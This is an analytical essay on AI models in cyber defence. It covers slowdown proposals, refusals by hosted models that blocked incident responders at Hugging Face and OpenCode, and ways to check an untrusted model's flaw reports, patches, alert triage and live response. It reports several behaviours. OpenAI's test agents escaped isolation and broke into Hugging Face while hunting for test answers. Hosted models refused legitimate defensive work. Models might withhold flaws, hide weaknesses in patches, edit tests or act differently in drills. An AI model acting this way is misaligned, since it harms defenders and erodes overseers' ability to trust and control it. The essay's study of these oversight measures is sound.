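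Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and researchers could learn little from them about misaligned agents. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes even an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and finally among governments worldwide. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one option he favours, in which a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before its developer could release it or develop it further. Capable models may evade the assessments meant to provide this evidence, a weakness the checkpoint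 shares with supervision.

Amodei doesn't want defenders to give up capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He expects the same systems, if properly directed, to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Supervised defence and slower development are therefore compatible, and he supports both.

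Anthropic's own slowdown has been modest so far. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He didn't say how serious the issues were, but this is at least one case where slowing down helped defence.

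Critics who share his worry find this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. If there are six more generations of Anthropic's models once self-improvement takes off, a number he considers optimistic, waiting periods of 14 days each would add up to 84 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and sees no explanation of why Amodei believes the company can build it safely.

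Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that if every powerful developer held back, this would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Christiano also thought it would be difficult to get countries to agree not to build powerful AI. The first reactions to Amodei's September essay partly support these doubts about restraint. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times attacked the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

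Companies might find it easier to keep finished models from the public. Elon Musk suggested this after endorsing Amodei's essay, though he doubted that research would slow down (reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding models would keep them away from malicious users but would do much less about misalignment, because an unreleased model still runs on its developer's computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Defenders would also have to wait for better models.

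## The case for giving defenders fewer restrictions

Many professional network defenders think the models available to them are too restricted, and that the restrictions now harm defence more than misaligned models do. They argue that attackers can pick a model that never refuses them. Most defenders, they say, rely on commercial models that refuse or stall when a request contains an intruder's code, and can't make up for the time lost during an intrusion.

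Suppose an intruder has got into the hospital's systems through the login flaw, and the security team has a log of the thousands of commands the intruder ran. To find out which patient records the intruder reached, the team sends the log to a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers. A filter that checks only the text may misclassify this as a request for help with an attack. If the filter blocks it, the team has to read the log by hand while the intruder may still be inside. In Axios's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio, says organisations no longer have time to detect, investigate and respond before the damage is done.

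In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security practitioner Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders have the most to gain from better models because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing chips and can check their own software before they release it. He argues that AI helps skilled teams of attackers less because they can already break into any organisation they choose. But he thinks attackers have so far used AI mostly to improve their existing methods, which makes the defenders' need less urgent. He wrote this on 1 July 2026, about a week before the break-in at Hugging Face.

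### The investigation at Hugging Face

After the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the intruder had done. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder's log held more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. The responders first sent material from the log, including large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, to leading hosted models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

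The responders then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Agents built on the model went through the whole log. They reconstructed the order of events, listed traces that could reveal the intruder elsewhere, worked out which passwords and access keys it had touched, and separated the real damage from the decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attack data and the credentials in it also stayed inside the company.

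The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that refusals blocked legitimate defensive work and that a freely available model could do the work instead. It is weaker evidence about delay, because Hugging Face didn't say how long the refusals delayed its response or that the intruder did more damage because of them. Slow alerts may also have delayed the response. The intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

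The case also does not show attackers choosing unrestricted models, since the intruder came from a test at OpenAI. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, offers more direct evidence of that choice. It reports that state-sponsored attackers moved to models on their own machines after being banned by vendors.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further when he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

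A second case followed in October. The South Korean broadcaster SBS News, in *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, relays an Axios report about OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Hackers had stolen access keys from its customers. Co-creator Dax Raad said the attackers kept going for 48 hours, and OpenCode had to run its own AI agents constantly in response. Hosted models helped at first, but began refusing when the investigation reached code that might be malicious. Refusals also interrupt work when there is no emergency. In *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a developer describes a security review in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex mapped out possible attacks and then wouldn't continue. The team finished the review with the open-weight models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

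Removing refusals wouldn't make the models' answers reliable, however. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS. It found that 63 per cent of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response, including false alarms, trouble spotting new threats and confident but wrong answers. When a model refuses, the hospital's team at least knows that it has no answer, whereas a confident wrong answer could persuade the team that the intruder never reached the patient records.

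### Control by the defending organisation

Cisco Talos calls the time and effort that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". It proposes "operational sovereignty", meaning that the defending organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. Talos proposes this partly because of refusals, and partly because a vendor can change its policies or update a model without notice, so a procedure that worked last month may fail during an attack. Talos thinks hosted models used to be good enough to justify these problems, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning.

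The hospital could get this control by running a model on its own hardware. It could then choose the model and its limits, but it would need expensive chips, which can take months to arrive, and specialists to run them. It could instead rent computing capacity from a company that adds no filters of its own. Talos warns that such capacity is often scarce, and that shared capacity may again come with filters.

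A third option is to keep the hosted model for everyday work and add a fallback. When the hosted model refuses a request, a gateway automatically passes it to a smaller, unrestricted model that the hospital controls. This costs less at the start, though the hospital has to maintain both systems and make sure they interpret requests the same way. The requests the vendor considered most dangerous also go to the model with the fewest limits. If a thief takes over an employee's account, the gateway will pass the thief's refused requests to that model too, unless the hospital adds its own check.

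Vendors offer vetted access as a solution, but it often arrives late. OpenCode got access to Daybreak Blue only after the models had begun to refuse, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the break-in. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that lists of approved organisations can't anticipate who will be attacked next. OpenAI reports that it has since extended access to NATO and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, but this doesn't help a hospital that hasn't applied. Blue's identity check is light, however, so the hospital could avoid much of the problem by joining before an attack.

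Joining Blue may still not be enough for the most sensitive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 2 per cent for the version for Blue members and 1.5 per cent for the general model. The requests included bypassing a login and combining several flaws into one attack, so the figures don't show whether the Blue version would analyse an intruder's log, which is what Hugging Face needed.

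### Training agents to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should go beyond removing refusals and train AI agents to attack the defenders' own systems. In their account, skilled human attackers are scarce and expensive, so they concentrate on valuable targets or use generic tools against everyone else. AI agents could make tailored attacks cheap enough to try on thousands of small targets, even if most fail.

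In an invented example, an attacker's agents try once to break into each of 10,000 small businesses, at $2 per attempt. If one attempt in 500 succeeds and each success brings in $5,000, the attacker spends $20,000 and takes $100,000. With human labour at $500 per attempt, the same campaign would cost $5 million. The businesses would have to cut the agents' success rate by four-fifths before the attacker stopped making money from them.

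Zhuo and colleagues think existing safeguards won't prevent this. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data or train the model to refuse, but an attacker who controls an open-weight model can retrain it. Defenders therefore need to predict how attackers will use such agents. Ordinary tools can report a long list of possible flaws. An agent that attacks the system shows which of them an intruder could use, so people can repair those first. OpenAI's later run on Linux worked this way.

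The training would happen on cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. An attack on a range either works or fails, so developers can reward successful attacks automatically and the agent can discover methods that no person has written down. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues considered this kind of training underexplored, because most attack agents still followed procedures designed by human experts. OpenAI has since released several models trained specifically for security work.

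Zhuo and colleagues would test each version of an attack agent and use the results to decide where it may run. The agent would stay on audited ranges, with few permissions and tamper-evident logs of everything it does. Developers would turn its findings into patches and tests, and use them to train separate agents that only find and repair flaws. Only these defensive agents would go into general use. Zhuo and colleagues admit that keeping the attack agents from criminals would be hard, and they suggest enforcing access limits in the surrounding system because a model's own alignment may not be enough.

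This plan mainly protects against misuse, but the isolation and the logs would also help with a misaligned agent. Much depends on the isolation, which can fail. In OpenAI's July test, its models found a way out of an environment that OpenAI (2026) described as "highly isolated". The defensive agents need supervision too, because an agent that can't attack can still write a patch with a hidden weakness, and it may miss a flaw that the attack agent left out of its findings.

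### What removing refusals would change

A model that doesn't refuse defenders may not refuse attackers either. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on hosted models because vendors monitor use and block abuse. But *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says attackers in recent breaches tricked models by passing the work off as legitimate defence. So at least some attackers use models with safeguards, and weaker safeguards would make their work easier.

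Supporters of fewer restrictions reply that attackers can use GLM 5.2 anyway. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote after the break-in that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without issue. This is a good argument for letting hosted models read attack logs, because GLM 5.2 did that well and blocking them denies attackers very little. The argument doesn't cover tasks that only the best closed models can do. Saxe puts open-weight models a few months behind closed ones, so if vendors removed every limit, attackers would get those capabilities a few months sooner.

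Removing a vendor's limits also does not make a model aligned, and a misaligned model can cause harm without a bad user. In OpenAI's July test, the models broke into Hugging Face without instructions from a malicious user, because they were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability.

In that case, removing limits probably made things worse, since OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that OpenAI had loosened one category of safeguard before its models attacked, and that vendors had left the same category in place when Hugging Face tried to investigate. Limits designed to prevent misuse can therefore also restrain a misaligned model, and a defender who removes them needs to replace that protection.

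Running a model locally protects the defender's data, but it doesn't show whether the model is misaligned. GLM 5.2 was still an untrusted model when it ran on Hugging Face's machines. Saxe worries more about Chinese models running commands on servers across the democratic world than about attackers getting stronger open models, and he wants American companies to release more open-weight models. That would reduce the risk of a foreign government controlling the model, but an American model could be misaligned too.

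### Supervision run by the defender

People who want fewer refusals can still accept supervision. Saxe wants the strongest hosted models to be widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Talos accepts safeguards as long as the organisation using the model controls them, and it concedes that a vendor's limits may be welcome for controlling agents in ordinary business use. Both object mainly to filters that block a request because of its wording. A supervisor can let the model read malicious code and still limit what the model does afterwards.

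The hospital could give the model a copy of the intruder's log but no connection to the live system. The model could examine every command, but it couldn't open a patient record or change the login software. An engineer would compare a sample of its findings with the original log. The model might still omit a stolen password, deliberately or by mistake, so the hospital could also replace passwords the model considered safe. Hugging Face took a similar precaution when it began replacing credentials more widely than its findings required.

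This kind of supervision resembles the controls that security teams already use. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts think people can largely control the risks from language models with familiar security measures and policy choices. According to *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose actions they can always contain. But Sabin also reports that AI agents are getting better at evading their restrictions, so defenders need to keep updating these controls.

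Defenders would have to prepare most of this before an attack. In *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, Milner and Weinberger of the security company Echo point out that a locally run model depends on an operating system, code libraries and other software that its users also need to vet. They don't recommend that every organisation run its own models. They want vendors' safeguards to depend on who is making a request, which systems that person controls and what authority they have, because an investigator and an intruder may submit the same command.

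A vendor also has one advantage over a hospital as a supervisor, because it sees repairs for many customers while each hospital sees only its own. If a model starts inserting the same odd weakness into many repairs, the vendor may be able to see the pattern. Talos suggests that organisations in the same sector could jointly pay for an unrestricted model and govern it themselves. Hospitals that did this could share reviewers and compare what the model did for each of them. However, they would have to agree on the rules, and in an attack on the whole sector they would all need the same computers at once.

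## Which cyber defence tasks can be checked

A hospital that supervises its own model still has to tell good work from bad, which is much easier for some tasks than for others. A reviewer can check the flaws a model reports far more easily than whether it has left any out. An engineer who tries to reproduce a reported flaw will fail if the flaw doesn't exist. But if the model finds a real flaw and doesn't report it, the engineer sees exactly what they would see if the software were sound.

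### Reports of flaws

A good bug report includes a script or input that makes the program misbehave (a reproducer), which the reviewer runs on their own copy of the program. A false report wastes some of the reviewer's time but changes nothing on the live system.

The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program with over twenty billion installations, have had a lot of practice checking vulnerability reports. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl on behalf of Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). After a few hours of review, Stenberg's team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

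A serious flaw can be just as quick to confirm. In September a researcher at Anthropic reported a mistake in how curl handles HTTP/2, a protocol for moving web data. The mistake could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the problem, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

A reproducer shows that the program misbehaves, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could use the misbehaviour. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, called 36 ordinary bugs, and decided that three weren't bugs. They had recently raised their threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why they accepted so few. The remaining report advised replacing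 correct code with code that contained the weakness the report described. The maintainers noticed, but a hospital that applied such advice from a model without reading it would have added the flaw to its own software.

Invented reports have become much rarer. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, February 2026) described Stenberg's complaints about a stream of low-quality AI reports. By November, Stenberg wrote that such reports had practically vanished since the spring and that AI tools now often supply good reproducers. His team's problem is now the number of accurate reports.

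### Flaws that go unreported

Mythos also reported finding no memory-safety flaws in its May scan of curl, and listed HTTP/2 among the parts it had covered. Memory-safety flaws are mistakes that let a program use memory it shouldn't. But curl's security notice *CVE-2026-18924* describes an HTTP/2 flaw of this kind in every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0. Version 8.21.0 came out in late June, so the flaw was in the code when Mythos scanned it. A second one, described in curl's *CVE-2026-10536*, affected versions up to 8.20.0 and was probably there too.

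Both flaws are minor and need unusual conditions, and nothing suggests that Mythos left them out on purpose. But the scan report would have read the same if Mythos had done so. Stenberg's team could test each of the five claimed vulnerabilities, but they could test the claim about memory safety only by searching the code again.

One way to measure what a searcher misses is to plant flaws and count how many it finds. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers put 63 flaws into real open-source programs written in C and Java. Systems built by seven teams then worked on the programs for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit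 a patch.

The organisers knew how many flaws had been planted, so they could tell that the systems had missed nine. The systems also found 18 real flaws, but nobody knows how many real ones they missed. The search continued after the final, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in real software by the following March.

DARPA's best-known figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts as a task any successful proof that a flaw exists, any patch, any correct verdict on an alert, and any bundle that links these, so $152 isn't the cost of a repair. The teams spent about $359,000 in all on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, although the money also paid for duplicated work and the search for real flaws.

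A hospital could plant flaws in a copy of its software and see how many its AI model reports. This would expose a careless model, or a misaligned one that withheld findings indiscriminately. But a model that could recognise the planted flaws could pass the test by reporting all of them while withholding a real one.

The hospital can also search for flaws with a tool that has no goals. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks whether any cause a crash. In *SoK*, a study of the DARPA competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs often accept only inputs with a complicated structure. Most of the competing systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. So when a model reports no flaws, a fuzzer can check that report fairly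 well for C code but hardly at all for Java code. It would probably also miss the hospital's login flaw, because a session that stays open doesn't cause a crash.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one model finds 40 flaws in the hospital's software, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second model found half of the first model's flaws, so if the searches were independent, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That puts the total near 60, and since the two models found 50 between them, about 10 remain. But two models with the same blind spots, or the same reason to hide something, would produce lists that overlap heavily, and the estimate of remaining flaws would be too low. The estimate is only useful if the second search is done by a different developer's model or by people.

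### One patch and three checks

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a flaw in PHP that shows what each check on a patch can establish. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints, so range(1, 4) gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The function crashed on range(9.9, []), where the first endpoint is a decimal number and the second is an empty list.

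PHP represents types of value, such as text or decimals, with internal numbers. To decide whether both endpoints were text, range() added their type numbers and looked at the size of the sum. Some mixed pairs produced a sum that made them look like two pieces of text, so the function tried to read text from a value that held none, and crashed.

There are two plausible patches. PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch keeps the sum but stops with an error, just before the function reads the text, if either value isn't text.

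The reviewer first repeats the original test by running range(9.9, []) on the patched program. Neither version crashes. Removing the patch and checking whether the crash returns also helps, because it shows whether the patch, rather than some other change, stopped the crash. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) applied this before-and-after test to 23 AI-written patches, and all passed, but the results came from the AI worker's own transcript and nobody reran the tests. A reviewer who distrusts the worker has to run them personally, because the transcript may be untrustworthy too.

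The next check is the project's regression tests, which are kept to catch changes that break something else. Both patches pass these too. The tests usually take minutes, and Le and colleagues chose projects that could be built and tested in under half an hour. The reviewer needs a copy of the tests that the worker couldn't edit. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, an agent repairing a web framework also rewrote one of the framework's tests. The change was harmless, but anyone who ran that version would have been relying on a test the worker had written.

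The third check is independent review. An engineer who reads the code will ask why it adds type numbers at all, and will notice that the defensive patch leaves the faulty sum in place. If they know PHP well, they will also try range(9.9, '0'), which is supposed to turn the text '0' into a number and count down from 9.9. The maintainers' patch does this, but the defensive patch stops with an error and would break any website that relies on the conversion.

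Le and colleagues could tell the two patches apart automatically because PHP's maintainers had added a test for exactly this input when they fixed the flaw. A newly discovered flaw has no such test, so someone has to write one. If the worker writes it, the test will cover only the cases the worker chose.

After all three checks, the reviewer knows that the maintainers' patch stops one crash, preserves the behaviour that the tests cover, and makes sense to an expert. Other pairs of inputs might still cause the same unsafe read, other parts of PHP might contain the same mistake, and the expert might have missed some effects of the change. Fuzzing range() with random pairs of values would help find other inputs that cause the unsafe read. It would help less against a worker that deliberately left a vulnerability, because the worker could choose one that random inputs almost never trigger.

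If the hospital later discovers that a patch was bad, it can restore the old version within minutes, but it can't take back any records that someone copied in the meantime.

### How often a passing patch is wrong

Le and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's models on 112 old flaws from 84 projects. The strongest, Opus 4.7, stopped the original crash in 90.2 per cent of cases, but only 60.7 per cent of its patches passed the tests that developers had written for their own fixes. About a third of its apparent successes failed this stricter test. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.0, scored 77.7 and 43.8 per cent, so patches are improving on both measures and the gap between the two is slowly closing. A patch that fails a developer's test may still have fixed the flaw, as the defensive PHP patch did.

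Studies in which experts read the patches found similar shares. *CodeMechanic* (2026) sorted 51 patches that had stopped the original attack. A third did the same as the developers' repair, another third blocked the reported problem but not related ones that the developers had also fixed, and the rest broke something the program was supposed to do. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws from the DARPA final to two general patching agents that used a model from early 2025. Experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches from one agent and 26 of the 57 from the other, although all had passed every automatic check. The teams that came first and second in the competition got 16 and 21 per cent of their patches wrong. Another finalist, Shellphish, submitted no wrong patches, but Zhang and colleagues think this is probably due to its strict filtering and which flaws it happened to patch.

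The rejected patches show some of the errors that automatic tests miss. Some agents stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations without fixing its cause. One patch fixed a crash in an image library but made the colours at the edges of pictures wrong. Another introduced a memory leak. Finding these errors took far more effort than making the patches. The experts needed about one person-week for each agent, while the models had cost $120 and $222 to run.

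Reviewers can automate part of this by having another agent attack the patched program. *P2Patch* (2026) did so for 101 known vulnerabilities, and in 41 per cent of runs the attacking agent got past patches that had already been accepted. Each successful attack became a new test that the next patch had to pass. This raised the score on a separate set of security tests, not used in the repair process, from 0.781 to 0.847 on one measure. A successful attack shows that the patch is bad, but, as in the search for flaws, an agent that reports nothing may have missed a way in or deliberately withheld it.

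People write incomplete patches too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites PyYAML, a widely used Python library, where an incomplete fix in 2020 left a second flaw that let attackers run code. If a hospital refuses a model's patches because a fifth of them might be wrong, it should also check how often its own programmers' patches are wrong.

All these error rates describe workers that were, as far as anyone knows, trying to do the job. Sabotage is a harder case, and there is little evidence on it. Open-source projects had long assumed that contributors meant well, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025), until someone using the name Jia Tan tried to slip a backdoor into XZ Utils, a tool that many Linux systems include. The DARPA organisers also planted a few backdoors. General patching agents could delete the ones with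 an obvious label, but no team patched a disguised one in a Java project. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the crash, which gave little indication of where the fault was.

Short patches leave less room to hide something. Half of the 23 patches in *The History Is the Detector* changed eight lines or fewer, and 21 of them touched a single file. The hospital can insist on patches of this size and send back any change that the repair doesn't need. It would then have to go without some larger repairs.

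### What a formal proof adds

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. People first write a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do. The proof then shows by logical steps that the code meets the specification, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step.

This division of labour suits an untrusted model well. The model can write the proof, which is often long and tedious, and the checker rejects it if any step is wrong. The reviewer doesn't have to read the proof, and has to trust only the specification and the checker, which can be a fairly small program.

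Unlike the other checks on code, a proof also prevents the model from hiding violations of the specification by failing to mention them. If the code can still violate the specification, no valid proof exists.

How much the check proves then depends on what the specification covers. In the PHP example, someone might specify that range() must never read a non-text value as text. The maintainers' patch meets this specification, but so do the defensive patch and a version of range() that rejects every request. To rule out the last two, the specification would have to state what range() should return for each permitted pair of values, including 9.9 and '0'.

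At the hospital, the engineers might specify that once a nurse logs out, no request from that session can open a patient record. Suppose the model repairs the login software and proves that the software meets this specification. If the software also has a "remember me" feature that starts a new session without asking for a password, the next person at the terminal can still read the records, even though the proof is correct.

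The engineers should therefore write the specification themselves, or read the model's version as suspiciously as they would read a patch. They also need a list of everything the proof assumes. A proof usually assumes, for instance, that the hardware and the tool that turns source code into a running program both work correctly. If any assumption is false, the proof may not apply to the system the hospital actually runs.

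Checking a finished proof normally takes a computer seconds to hours. Writing a good specification can take people weeks, and it is very hard to prove anything about large existing programs. Proofs are therefore most practical for small, critical parts of a program, such as the few lines that decide when a session ends.

### Settings and suspicious programs

Many intrusions exploit a bad setting rather than a flaw in the code. In a configuration review, the model reads the hospital's firewall rules and access permissions and points out the dangerous ones. An engineer can easily check these claims by looking up the rule the model names and seeing what it allows.

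The model's omissions are also easier to check for here than in code, because the hospital has a limited number of settings and can list them, while a program can receive endlessly many inputs. An ordinary tool can check every firewall rule to see whether any route leads from the visitors' wireless network to the patient records. This takes minutes once the hospital has written down which routes it forbids.

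The check still misses dangers that the written policy doesn't mention, and differences between the file the tool reads and the settings in force on the machines. Two permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together, for example if one account can change a backup script and another runs that script with full control of the server. The hospital can quickly reverse a bad setting if it kept the old one, but this doesn't undo any leaks that happened while the bad setting was in force.

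Malware analysis is harder to check. Suppose a hospital finds an unknown program on a server and asks the model what it does. The model answers that the program copies passwords and sends them to a particular address. An engineer can test this in perhaps an hour by running the program on an isolated machine, typing in a fake password and seeing whether it goes to that address.

The engineer can't confirm in the same way that the program does nothing else. The program might wait for a certain date to act, or behave differently when it detects that it is on a test machine. If the model mentions one address and leaves out a second, the hospital will block the first and believe it is safe. A full analysis by an expert can take days and may still miss something.

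As with the intruder's log, the hospital can rely less on the answer by wiping the server and replacing every password ever stored there. The analysis by itself changes nothing, so irreversible mistakes come from acting on it too narrowly.

### Alerts and live intrusions

Security software produces far more alerts than people can investigate, so a model that sorts them would be very useful. Engineers investigate the alerts it escalates and soon find out whether it was right, but usually nobody checks the ones it dismisses.

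In the DARPA final, the organisers tested a related task by sending the teams 13 warnings from tools that inspect code without running it. Eight of the warnings described real flaws. Three teams relied mainly on finding an input that triggered the flaw, so they couldn't show that a warning was false, because failing to find such an input didn't mean that none existed. One of these teams also wrongly matched two of the false warnings to flaws it had found elsewhere. Teams that let a model judge each warning could answer all of them, and the best got 10 right. Calling every warning real would have got 8 right, so with so few cases this is weak evidence that the models judged the warnings well.

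The hospital can check the alerts the model dismisses by re-examining a sample. Suppose the model dismisses 1,900 alerts in a day and an engineer re-examines 100 at random. If an intrusion set off only one of the dismissed alerts, the engineer has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. If it set off 20, the chance of seeing at least one is about two-thirds. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch a model that often dismisses real attacks, but it would probably miss a model that does so once, at a moment that matters. The hospital can reopen a dismissed alert as long as it keeps the logs, but by then the intruder may have had days to work.

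Live incident response is the hardest task to supervise because the model acts during the attack. For example, it might conclude that an intruder is copying patient records and propose disconnecting the records server. The engineer on duty can confirm that the log entries the model cites exist, ideally by checking a copy of the log that the model can't write to. But the engineer has only a few minutes, which isn't enough to find out whether the model missed a second intruder or whether a smaller step would have worked.

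Since the engineer can't check the reasoning in time, it makes sense to sort the actions beforehand by whether the hospital could reverse them. The hospital can reconnect a laptop or reopen a suspended account in the morning, but it can't recover evidence from a disk the model has wiped. It could let the model take reversible steps at once, with each step expiring unless someone confirms it, and require a person's approval for the rest.

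Even a reversible step can do permanent harm in a hospital. If the model cuts off the system that tells nurses which drugs to give, restoring it an hour later doesn't undo a missed dose. Waiting also does harm, because the intruder keeps copying records. A drill on an isolated copy of the network would show how the model handles a staged attack and give the engineers time to examine each decision. However, a model that recognised the drill might behave differently in a real attack.

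The table ranks the tasks by how easily a reviewer who distrusts the worker can check them, easiest first. The times are rough estimates except those for curl, whose maintainers confirmed single reports within hours, and for Le and colleagues' projects, which ran their tests in under half an hour.

| Task | What a reviewer can establish | What the check misses | Time needed | Undoing a bad result |
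|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formally verified code | The code meets its specification for every input | Anything the specification omits; false assumptions | Seconds to hours for the proof, up to weeks for the specification | Restore the old code; stolen data is lost |
| Report of a flaw, with a reproducer | The program misbehaves as the report claims | Whether an attacker could use it; flaws the model didn't report | Minutes to hours | Nothing to undo unless someone follows bad advice |
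| Configuration review | Each named setting is dangerous; no listed setting breaks the written policy | Gaps in the policy; harmful combinations; settings that differ on the live machines | Minutes to hours | Restore the old settings; leaked data is lost |
| Patch | The known attack fails, existing tests pass and an expert finds the change sensible | Other routes to the same flaw; well-hidden weaknesses | Under half an hour for tests, hours or more for review | Restore the old code; stolen data is lost |
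| Malware analysis | The program does what the model says it does | Anything else the program does | About an hour per claim, days for a full analysis | Wipe machines and replace passwords as a precaution |
| Alert triage | Escalated alerts are real or false | Most wrongly dismissed alerts | Minutes per alert | Reopen the alert; the intruder keeps the time gained |
| Live incident response | The cited evidence exists and the action is on an approved list | Better alternatives; other intruders; side effects | Minutes, during the attack | Possible for some actions, impossible for others |
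| Claim that software has no flaws left | Other searches also found nothing | Any flaw that all the searchers missed or withheld | No natural end | Search again; harm already done remains |

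## Whether weaker or restrained models can keep pace with attackers

A hospital that can't check an untrusted model's work well enough could give the work to a weaker trusted model instead. This loses little if the weaker model finds nearly all the flaws that matter. But if it misses flaws that attackers' models can find, the hospital is still exposed to those attackers, even though it has avoided the risk from its own untrusted model.

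### What a weaker model would still find

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a range of them to look for insecure settings in the cloud platform where its researchers work. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used a staging copy of the platform with the same weaknesses but no real data. Staff assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

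The staff used the models in three ways: a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an agent probed the staging copy by itself, and a security researcher worked alongside a model and approved each action before it ran. Every model found problems worth fixing. AISI concludes that defenders would probably learn something valuable from any recent language model.

The source-code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of severe flaws, but many were exaggerated. Some of the reported flaws were deliberate design choices, and others were covered by protections elsewhere in the code. Only experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time. The other two methods both found a serious weakness that let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a chain of five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have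 missed it. One model with strong cyber skills found the chain for under £150, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model time.

This only partly supports deferral. All the models were frontier models, and a trusted model might be weaker than any of them. AISI doesn't name the models or report how many found the five-step chain. "Worth fixing" is also a low standard, since a model could meet it by pointing out one carelessly granted permission.

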